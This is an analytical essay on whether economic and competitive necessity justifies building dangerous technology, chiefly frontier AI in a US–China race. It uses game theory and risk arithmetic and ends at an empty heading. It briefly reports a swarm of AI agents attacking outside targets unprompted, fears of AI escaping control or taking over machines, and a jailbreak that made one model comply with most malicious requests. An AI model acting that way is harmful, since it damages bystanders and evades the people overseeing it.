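# Can economic and competitive necessity justify developing a dangerous technology?

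## What the argument says and what it has to show

People who build a technology they admit is dangerous often say they cannot stop, because the technology is worth too much to give up or because a rival would build it anyway. This is the necessity argument, the claim that developers must continue because economic or competitive pressure leaves them no acceptable alternative. People can make it about a new weapon or a profitable chemical, and the largest current case is artificial intelligence (AI).

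In this report, a dangerous technology is one that can do serious harm, largely to people who did not choose the risk. A laboratory pathogen that may escape into a city fits this definition, but an experimental aircraft that may kill its test pilot does not. People who argue that they must develop a dangerous technology usually would not bear most of the harm, so their argument needs more scrutiny than it would if they were risking their own lives.

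### The argument in premises

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the fullest recent statements of the argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held off, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and that authoritarian states would carry on even if every company in the democracies held off, by agreement or by law. He could not see how anyone would persuade those states to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce a halt.

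Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. The technology brings large gains, or power, to whoever has it.
2. If we stop, others will develop it.
3. Our stopping would therefore cost us much and prevent little.
4. No agreement can hold everyone back.
5. So we may, or must, continue.

Step 3 follows from the first two only if the others would develop the technology about as soon as we would and about as dangerously. Step 5 does not follow from the first four without a moral premise, which people who use the argument rarely state, that a party may expose others to serious harm if it would lose a lot by holding back and prevent little. If a clerk is offered a bribe and knows that a colleague will take it if he refuses, few people conclude that he may take the money, even though he would gain from it, his refusal would prevent nothing, and he has no hope of organising the whole office to refuse.

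Stopping and continuing are also not the only options, and Amodei never wrote as if they were. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. One remedy that bears directly on the argument is Amodei's proposal that democracies deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, then use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

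By September Amodei wanted much more than that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. He called this pacing. Two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet's machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, nearly all of it to bystanders. He still held that not building AI could hand it to authoritarian powers, but he now proposed that companies in democracies set limits together, and that an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments follow. The claim he had presented in January as a fact about the world was partly a forecast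 of how people in his own position would behave, and by September some of them were behaving differently, at least in words.

Governments put the argument more bluntly. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," US President Donald Trump told a television interviewer in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Asked whether America should accept the risks of AI to beat China, he called them manageable. Someone who thinks the danger is small has little need for a necessity argument, because weighing the risks against the benefits would be enough. The argument becomes interesting when the speaker accepts that the danger is grave and wants to proceed anyway.

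### Four claims that people run together

Statements like these usually mix a prediction, an economic claim, a claim about replaceability and a claim about security. These claims rest on different premises, and different evidence would refute them.

| Claim | What it needs | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It will happen anyway (prediction) | Premise 2 for every capable developer, premise 4, and a date | Evidence that the few capable developers could all hold back for the period in question |
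| We cannot afford to forgo it (economic) | Premise 1, read as wealth, and wealth that reaches us | Gains that go to someone else, or that a later start would mostly preserve |
| Our stopping makes no difference (replaceability) | Premise 2, with substitutes about as fast and about as dangerous | Rivals who would be much slower without us, or who would follow our example |
| A worse party would get it first (security) | Premise 1, read as power; premise 2 for a particular rival; and a rival who would do more harm with it | A rival who cannot overtake, a lead that confers no power, or a danger that is the same whoever builds |

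The prediction that the technology is inevitable is the weakest support for the conclusion, because it gives no date. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) discusses superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every intellectual task. He observes that almost anything will happen over a long enough future, and that people slide from "it will happen eventually" to "we should build it today". Death is also certain, but people don't treat that as a reason to die now. The claim becomes testable once it specifies a number of years. Borretti thinks it then fails, since by his count only two companies, both in one city, are at the frontier, and only two countries are in the race. His count is strict and leaves out Google and Meta. Such concentration shows that few parties would have to stop, but not that they would.

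In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits treats the same claim as the latest case of technological determinism, the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start work on them. His main counterexample is the smartphone, which seemed a permanent part of teenage life until American school districts began to ban it. The bans are evidence that societies can reverse a use of a technology, but little evidence about whether they can hold back development, because the phones already existed. Eisikovits also points out that AI companies profit when the public thinks their product is inevitable, which is a reason to check the claim but not to think it false. Not all of these companies make the claim. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer announced that "superintelligence is arriving" but, in the same post, urged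 the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable.

A developer with no competitors could still make the economic claim. Amodei puts the money at stake in AI at trillions of dollars a year, and thinks the sum explains why even modest restraints fail. Borretti replies that if humans lose control of the economy that superintelligence creates, they will not receive the gains, however large. He adds that rich societies regularly give up valuable things, such as nuclear power, which he calls "effectively illegal everywhere" (an exaggeration). Neither reply removes the harm done by delay. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the harm from a two-year delay is what people lose in those two years, and defenders of the economic claim often count the whole value of the technology instead.

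Replaceability is a matter of degree. Suppose a technology would arrive in 24 months if we continue and in 27 if we stop. Stopping then delays it by three months, and the value of stopping depends on how much good that delay would do. Stopping can have a larger effect than it first appears when followers depend on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6–7 months behind American ones, and would be about 13–14 months behind if they could not copy or build on American work. On that estimate, an American slowdown would slow China as well. This dependence would not help a leader who stopped for good, because a follower would eventually pass them.

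The security claim conflicts with the replaceability claim, though speakers often make both together. If it makes no difference who builds the technology, nobody has a reason to be first, and if it makes a great difference, our stopping changes who ends up with it. A consistent version says that stopping would not change when the technology arrives but would give it a worse owner. That version requires the side that develops the technology first to end up much better off than the side that comes second. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump asserted such an advantage in September, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. He added that winning would itself help address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). That claim about risks is a further premise, and it holds only if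 the winner keeps control of what it has built.

The argument has to say how large a lead would be enough. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, put America only six to nine months ahead of China and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks for the missing steps: which capabilities the lead must be in, how large it must be, how long it must last, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination. When the AI-policy researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead should be, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian infers that the working answer is "the larger, the better". Without a threshold, no lead can ever be enough, and no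 evidence about the actual gap could count against the argument.

The argument needs premise 4 to count against coordinated restraint, in which each rival holds back on condition that the others do too. Without it, replaceability and security are arguments only against unilateral restraint, in which one developer or state holds back whatever its rivals do.

### Necessary, beneficial, justified, excused

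An act is beneficial on balance if it does more good than harm compared with not doing it. It is necessary only if no acceptable alternative exists. Suppose developing a technology at full speed brings gains of 100 and expected harm of 30, while developing it at half speed brings gains of 90 and expected harm of 10. Full speed gives a net gain of 70 over stopping, so it is beneficial on balance. It is not necessary, because half speed is available and gives a net gain of 80. Conversely, the least bad course in a disaster may be necessary and still leave everyone worse off than before.

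Political defences of AI tend to cite its benefits, but the argument requires showing that developing it is necessary. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management, and praised the prosperity it brings. Even if all of that is true, developing AI more slowly could still be better.

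The words "may, or must, continue" are also ambiguous between a justification and an excuse. Justifying an act means showing that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances, whereas excusing it means conceding that it was wrong but showing that the agent is not to blame. A captain who throws cargo overboard to keep the ship afloat has a justification. A driver who runs down a pedestrian while a hijacker holds a gun to his head has, at most, an excuse.

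Whether the developer is offering a justification or an excuse matters a great deal to everyone else. If continuing the work is right, other developers in the same position may do the same, and a government that wants to stop them has to explain why. If continuing is wrong but excusable, the government has good reason to stop the work or remove the pressure, and the people harmed may still have a claim. "We had no choice" sounds like an excuse, while "Someone responsible has to get there first" is a justification. The five steps above are meant to establish a justification, and the law attaches conditions to both pleas.

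### When every side reasons this way

Each rival can make the same argument about the others. Premise 2 is then true for America partly because China accepts the argument, and vice versa. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two simple games show different ways this can arise. In both, sides A and B each choose to hold back or to race. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

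In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is A's best choice whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though both would get 3 if they both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each side gains by breaking the promise. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating, would help.

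The stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best to hold back if B holds back (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1), so neither side has a dominant strategy. Once both sides are holding back, neither has a reason to switch, and the same is true once both are racing. The sides lack assurance about each other, so fear alone can start a race.

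The two tables differ only in whether a side prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. A large advantage for the winner makes racing alone more attractive, while a danger that would also strike the winner favours restraint. Borretti answers "if we don't do it, China will" by arguing that China can also see why building superintelligence would be catastrophic, so both governments have a selfish reason to cooperate. In effect, he denies that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If he is wrong about how either government ranks the outcomes, mutual understanding will not be enough to sustain the agreement.

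How much weight diplomatic statements deserve depends on the same comparison. On 19 November 2026 Trump said that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of AI in any form (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). The next day he said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found little further detail in China's record of the meeting. Such statements could begin to build the missing assurance in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they are nearly worthless until someone can check and enforce them. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged in September that significant global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident, even though leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown.

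### Where the views part

One view is that a valuable technology cannot be held back for long. Its truth depends on whether people have in the past delayed or abandoned technologies that were worth a great deal to them, and on what made that possible.

Others argue that restraint is possible, but that stopping would leave the technology to a worse rival. They have to show that the rival would go ahead without us and overtake us, and that coming second would be as bad as they fear.

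Critics of both reply that competitive pressure does not excuse the developer, whatever its rivals do. Their case is mainly moral, but it too depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much of that danger an economic gain could outweigh.

The remaining view is that rivals can and should hold back together. It depends on which of the two games they are playing, whether competing companies can slow down without ruin, and whether rival states can agree on limits and verify that the other side keeps them.

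## The view that a valuable technology cannot be held back

People who hold this view believe that so many people want what the technology offers, and so many could build it, that somebody will. Few of them believe that any particular inventor had to succeed. The most careful statement of the view leaves open how soon somebody will build the technology.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A capability is something people can do, such as crossing an ocean by air, and different machines might provide it. If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, researchers may get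 there by an indirect one, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though research in general continued. Supporters of a permanent ban hope for the second outcome, and the conjecture can't be used to prove that they will fail, because their failure is one of its assumptions. Bostrom's reason for that assumption still carries some weight against bans, because if a technology keeps getting easier to build, more and more people could break the ban.

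The condition that development does not cease matters most for dangerous technologies, because they could themselves end development, for example if an engineered pathogen destroyed civilisation.

Bostrom also allows that funding decisions can make some capabilities arrive sooner, that the order of arrival may affect the outcome, and that people may never use a capability they obtain. None of his claims rules out a delay of fifty years.

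### Dafoe on competition as selection

Bostrom does not say what would push a reluctant society to adopt a technology. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed that military and economic competition does, in academic work published in 2015, and explained the idea in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Some historians had objected that a technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. Dafoe answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

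Societies can ignore a new technology until one of them adopts it and becomes richer or stronger. Its neighbours then have to adopt the technology too or lose resources to the first adopter. After enough rounds, most of the surviving societies are ones that adopted, whatever their members wanted. Nobody has to intend this outcome. It also does not require frequent wars, because governments and companies anticipate defeat and adopt early. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes.

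Dafoe's main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had lost the technology. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted the bombardment to stop. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the new government then tried to learn Western industry as fast as it could. Dafoe concludes that Japan could keep to its choice only until Western powers forced another on it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less time.

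Selection of this kind favours whatever wins, whether or not it is good for people. Dafoe mentions farming, which probably left the median person less healthy for thousands of years. So even if he is right about what competition makes people adopt, it may not make them better off. He also grants that military competition has weakened in the modern era, although the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments.

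### The Mechanize essay

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make the much bolder claim that people will end up inventing much the same things, in much the same order and manner, whatever anyone chooses now (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop.

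Their first evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for both Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office with nearly identical telephone designs. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom they quote, considered such multiple discoveries normal and thought that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, wrote that if this pattern held generally, replaying history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

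Barnett and colleagues add that inventions come soon after their prerequisites. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe similarly argues that the key ideas behind neural networks came long before they were useful, because computing was too expensive. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so a long delay became unlikely.

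The essay's other evidence comes from civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spaniards had been apart for over 10,000 years. Both had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and professional armies. The essay concludes that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will eventually find.

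They anticipate the reply that people have given up valuable technologies before. Nuclear power, they say, was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of abstinence is weak evidence. They think the proper test is a technology with no substitute and a large, quick payoff, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. They also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and America's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

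The test is reasonable, but Barnett and colleagues apply it loosely. The British machines and the encryption methods already existed, so those were failures to stop a technology from spreading, not from being developed. Nuclear weapons are also an awkward example because, as Borretti notes, Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted them and none has them today. Unless someone specifies beforehand how quick and how large the payoff must be, a defender can dismiss any technology that people did hold back by saying its payoff was too slow or too small.

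### The money in AI

If technologies that bring large, quick gains are hard to hold back, AI is likely to be one of them. The Mechanize founders expect any country that forgoes AI to fall far behind. They also expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. A person cleaning a room with better tools still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

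Companies are spending as if they agree that the gains will be large. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that the four companies planned to raise capital spending by 77% from the previous year, though some of the total is unrelated to AI. Revenue is smaller but also large. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to the single source behind Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI was close to $70 billion, but it also relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not confirm the figure.

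If both revenue figures are right, the four companies plan to spend more than five times what the two leading developers take in. Most of the economic incentive therefore comes from gains that investors expect but have not yet seen, and those expectations can fall. Even if they do, the data centres will still be there, and their owners will want to use them. Dafoe calls this technological momentum, meaning that it is hard to change course once people have invested in a system.

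### How much the evidence supports

The comparison between Aztecs and Spaniards leaves out that the Spaniards had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these. Societies that converge in broad outline can therefore be many centuries apart on a particular technology. The outcome also supports Dafoe, since the side with steel and guns conquered the other.

Simultaneous invention is better evidence, but for a narrower claim. It shows that if Bell had given up, Gray would have produced a telephone, so one inventor's restraint would have achieved almost nothing. But nobody had asked Bell and Gray to hold back together, and no government was trying to stop them. We can therefore infer little from their near tie about what happens when all the capable inventors agree to wait, or when the law makes them.

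Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence of inevitability if the inventors did not work independently. Borretti observes that leading AI researchers keep moving between the same few companies, which have all turned to the same methods at about the same time. If the researchers take their ideas with them, the companies are not separate inventors, and holding back a fairly small group of researchers might hold back all the companies.

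A more general objection is that technology could have developed in many other ways. New technologies mostly combine older ones. A hundred components allow 161,700 combinations of three and about 75 million of five, so inventors can try only a small fraction of them. Some of those they try get an early lead by accident, then attract the money, skills and infrastructure that keep them ahead. After Americans built spread-out cities around the car, for instance, dense centres for pedestrians became hard to create.

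Dafoe thinks many such claims are "probably overstated", and that people usually took the path with the better balance of costs and benefits. Wiblin suggests, as a moderate view, that early investment could have brought in electric cars five or ten years sooner. Most of those 75 million combinations are also useless, and inventors who can see this will tend to converge on the few that work. Path dependence probably affects when technologies arrive, in what order and in what form, but it is less likely to keep a broad and useful capability out of reach permanently.

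The order in which technologies are developed may matter a great deal when one of them is dangerous. Engineers could have invented the seat belt before the car, and people would not have had to wait decades for it. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the Mechanize essay, rejects total determinism and argues that people can steer the order of development, an approach known as differential technological development. Dafoe considers the idea important but hard to carry out. Someone has to find two workable paths, predict where each will lead, and choose one that investors are not already funding.

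Selection also takes time. Japan went without guns for about two centuries before it suffered for it, and a two-year delay to test a technology would not let a rival conquer or bankrupt a country unless those two years gave the rival an enormous advantage. Defenders of the view say that AI might give such an advantage. They may be right, but then their case rests on a forecast about AI, and history adds little to it. As Dafoe's wind tunnel comparison suggests, governments may adopt a technology out of fear long before a rival could defeat them, but they may have misjudged the threat.

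### A few firms and a narrow supply of chips

Unlike Hall and Héroult, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, need hundreds of billions of dollars. That expense makes AI hard to give up, but it also keeps most people from competing. Borretti counts few contenders at the frontier and contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which even North Korea could build. The hardware is concentrated as well. Nvidia alone earned $89 billion from data centres in the quarter to late July, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026). A government that wanted to slow frontier AI would therefore have few companies to deal with.

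The list may get longer, because if computing keeps getting cheaper, as Dafoe expects, a university will eventually be able to train a model that only a giant company can train today. Control over chips can therefore delay development, for a time that depends on how fast costs fall, but probably can't stop it permanently.

The number of capable builders matters even on the view of Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argued that people could choose not to build artificial general intelligence until they were confident it was safe. By AGI he means fast, cheap AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially every field. In a comment, Barnett denied that AI companies are caught in a collective-action problem. He wrote that they already have reason to weigh the risk, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill their own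 staff and investors. In his view, they appear to be racing because they disagree about how big the risk is and how much growth is worth.

If he is right, the pace depends on whichever capable company is most optimistic. Among a thousand such companies, one would always be willing to go ahead, but if there are only three or four, persuading one or two could change when the technology arrives. That seems inconsistent with the claim that choices make no difference.

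### Who gets the gains

Borretti objects that humans would not share in the wealth superintelligence creates. The usual answer is that governments would tax the machines and pay everyone an income, but Borretti doubts that this would last. A state that no longer needed its people's labour would have little reason to educate or support them, and with total surveillance it would have little reason to fear them either.

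This is a worst case, and Borretti asserts more of it than he proves. Norway's government draws large revenues from oil and still looks after its citizens, so a state can have income that does not depend on their work without abandoning them. But even if Borretti is entirely right, his objection does not show that people will refrain from building the technology. A company decides whether to build according to what its owners expect to gain, and they may expect to do well even if most people lose. The objection does weaken the moral argument that the technology's enormous value justifies exposing others to the danger, because those others may never benefit.

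### Belief in inevitability

Belief in inevitability can also help to start a race. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) gives the example of the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written. It warned President Franklin Roosevelt that atomic bombs were possible and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb before Germany did. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one, and Einstein came to regret signing the letter. The scientists' fear was reasonable in 1939, but the case shows that a country can race to build a weapon that its rival is barely pursuing.

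Borretti sees the same thing in AI. Executives who are certain that superintelligence is coming soon conclude that they must build it first, and safety researchers who are equally certain do not campaign to stop it. Dafoe fairly replies to complaints of this sort that people who want to change history need an accurate picture of what they can change, or they will waste their effort where competition cancels it out. But an accurate picture has to include the effect of believing that the technology cannot be held back. If each company builds because it is sure the others will, some of the pressure would ease if they stopped being sure.

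### Now, by us, at this speed

The evidence makes it fairly likely that people will eventually obtain a very useful capability if research continues and nobody maintains a ban indefinitely. To justify its work, a developer also needs to show that the technology will arrive now and that it must come from this developer and at this speed.

Justifying "now" requires evidence that nobody could delay the technology long enough to make it safer, and Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible. Justifying "by us" requires a substitute close behind, as Gray was for Bell. A company far ahead of its competitors has no such substitute, and neither does a group of companies that could all stop together.

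The Mechanize founders say the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. They favour hastening it because of its expected benefits, not its inevitability: abundance, and medical cures that would greatly extend billions of lives. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, objects that this half of their case is a paragraph and a half of possibilities with no evidence. The promised cures are a real reason for haste, but the strength of that reason depends on how many lives an earlier start would save and how much danger it would add.

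The essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". The invitation makes sense only if engineers can affect when the technology arrives. If so, they can also delay it by staying away, unless someone else takes the job.

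## The view that stopping hands the technology to a worse rival

If an engineer turns down the job, someone less careful or with worse intentions may take it. The security form of the necessity argument starts from this possibility. Its proponents accept that the technology is dangerous, but claim that holding back while others continue would increase the danger.

### The fear of coming second

When Amodei called stopping untenable in January 2026, he also warned that AI systems might escape human control. He saw "genuine tension" between taking time to prevent that and keeping democracies ahead of autocracies. He gave so much weight to staying ahead because he thought AI could make an autocracy more powerful at home and abroad. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse the worst orders, and AI could replace them. Abroad, he thought a state without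 powerful AI would be about as outmatched by a state with it as mice are by humans. He was not confident that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, because AI might find its submarines or disable the satellites that warn of a launch. He also expected each generation of AI to help build the next, which might make the leading country very hard to catch.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He used the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition beat one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributed this to a lead of 20–30 years in military technology. He argued that a lead of one to three years in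 superintelligence could be as decisive, because automated researchers would do decades of weapons research in that time.

Two differences weaken the comparison with the Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's soldiers already had their better weapons. A country one year ahead in AI would still have to design, build and deploy new weapons before its lead ran out, unless it could shut down the other side's forces by hacking alone, which Aschenbrenner thought possible. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, from AI Frontiers, considers it unlikely that either country could keep for long a lead large enough to spread its values worldwide. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the case for racing to the premise that AI can give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world. But the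 security argument requires only a large winner's advantage (the gap between coming first and coming second). A rival who could blackmail its neighbours would have that advantage without ruling the world.

Both men wanted room to slow down. Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of about two years, so that the United States could afford to pause for perhaps six months to check its systems at a critical moment. Once its rivals saw that they had lost, it would offer them a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits. He called a treaty before then "fanciful", because breakout, a secret or sudden return to development, would be too tempting. Amodei's plan to deny chips to autocracies had the same purpose, though he thought it could gain a few years at most, since they would eventually make their own.

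### Trump on slowing down

President Trump also cites China as the rival but mostly denies the danger. In September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", the Associated Press reported. He rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up quickly, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. House Speaker Mike Johnson came closer to the security argument. He wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but warned that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

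At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said "we won't allow that to happen" about attempts to "control and stifle" AI (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). Hürriyet Daily News noted that his usual reason is that international rules could hold America back in its race with China. Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* reports that he also objected to putting American innovation under foreign control. That objection is about sovereignty and would apply even if America had no rival, so it doesn't support the security argument.

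### When continuing lowers the danger

Leave the gains aside and count only the chance of a catastrophe over a fixed period, say ten years. Let

- *a* be the chance of catastrophe if we develop the technology,
- *b* be the chance if only the rival develops it,
- *q* be the chance that the rival goes ahead after we stop.

If we continue, the danger is *a*. If we stop, it is *q* × *b*, because a technology that nobody builds does no harm. Continuing therefore lowers the danger only if

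*a* < *q* × *b*

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 10% and *b* is 15%. Continuing is then safer only if *q* exceeds 10/15, or two thirds. If the rival is 80% likely to go ahead, stopping leaves a danger of 12%, so continuing is safer by two percentage points. If the rival is only 50% likely to go ahead, stopping leaves a danger of 7.5% and is safer.

Since *q* cannot be more than 100%, the argument fails unless *b* is greater than *a*. Even when a rival is certain to go ahead, we have no safety reason to continue unless our being in the race makes the world less dangerous.

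Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern disclosure and misuse, and are much weaker evidence about who would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it criticises.

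If we continue, the rival will probably continue too, so *a* has to cover the danger from both systems. People tend to count only the danger from our own careful work when they compare it with the danger from the rival's careless work. Suppose our system carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and the rival's carries 15%. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or about 19%, which is higher than the 15% chance if only the rival goes ahead. To get *a* down to 10%, our work would have to cut the danger from the rival's system from 15% to about 5%.

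A careful developer has to explain how its own work would make a rival's technology less dangerous. Amodei answers that only comparable AI can defend against hostile AI. Aschenbrenner answers that a country far enough ahead can impose safety rules on the others. Both answers work only if the winner gains a large advantage, and Aschenbrenner's also requires the winner to use it well.

### Rivals who learn from us and rivals who hurry us

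Our own effort may speed the rival up. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones, and Aschenbrenner feared Chinese spies would steal the algorithms or the finished models. To the extent they are right, *q* is lower than it seems, because a rival with nothing to copy is less likely to succeed within the ten years. If it does succeed, it will be later, when it may have better safety methods, which would lower *b*.

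Aschenbrenner also predicted that leaps in American AI would make the Chinese government take the technology seriously. If so, part of the Chinese effort he wanted America to beat would be a response to America's own. *Against Aschenbrenner* builds on this point to object that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. By Anthropic's account, Beijing has already put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and it would not drop that effort just because Americans talked about AI differently.

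Competition can also raise *a*. Anthropic expects companies in a close race to release models sooner and with fewer checks, and governments to delay safety rules for fear of falling behind. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of two months would leave no margin for safety. He also expected strong temptations to strike first, and a war over AI would be a catastrophe even if the AI worked perfectly.

The table shows what such changes do to the illustrative example.

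| Case | *a* | *b* | Continuing is safer only if *q* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| The rival has less to copy, arrives later and builds more safely | 10% | 12% | 83% |
| Competition makes us hurry | 14% | 15% | 93% |
| Both changes together | 14% | 12% | no value is high enough |

The size of a developer's lead creates a problem for anyone who uses this argument to defend full speed. A developer who is two years ahead can pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, so the rival gives it little reason to hurry. A developer who is two months ahead would lose first place with the same pause, but races that close are also the most dangerous. A supporter can reply that the developer should go fast now and save its lead for the riskiest stage. That plan is reasonable if the developer can say how it will recognise that stage and will stop when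 it gets there.

Restrictions on chips have a similar effect. Days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, his government moved to stop data centres in several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. If such measures work, they lower *q* within any given period, which strengthens the case for slowing down. Amodei draws that conclusion, but Trump's government rejects a slowdown.

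### Rule by the rival as a harm in itself

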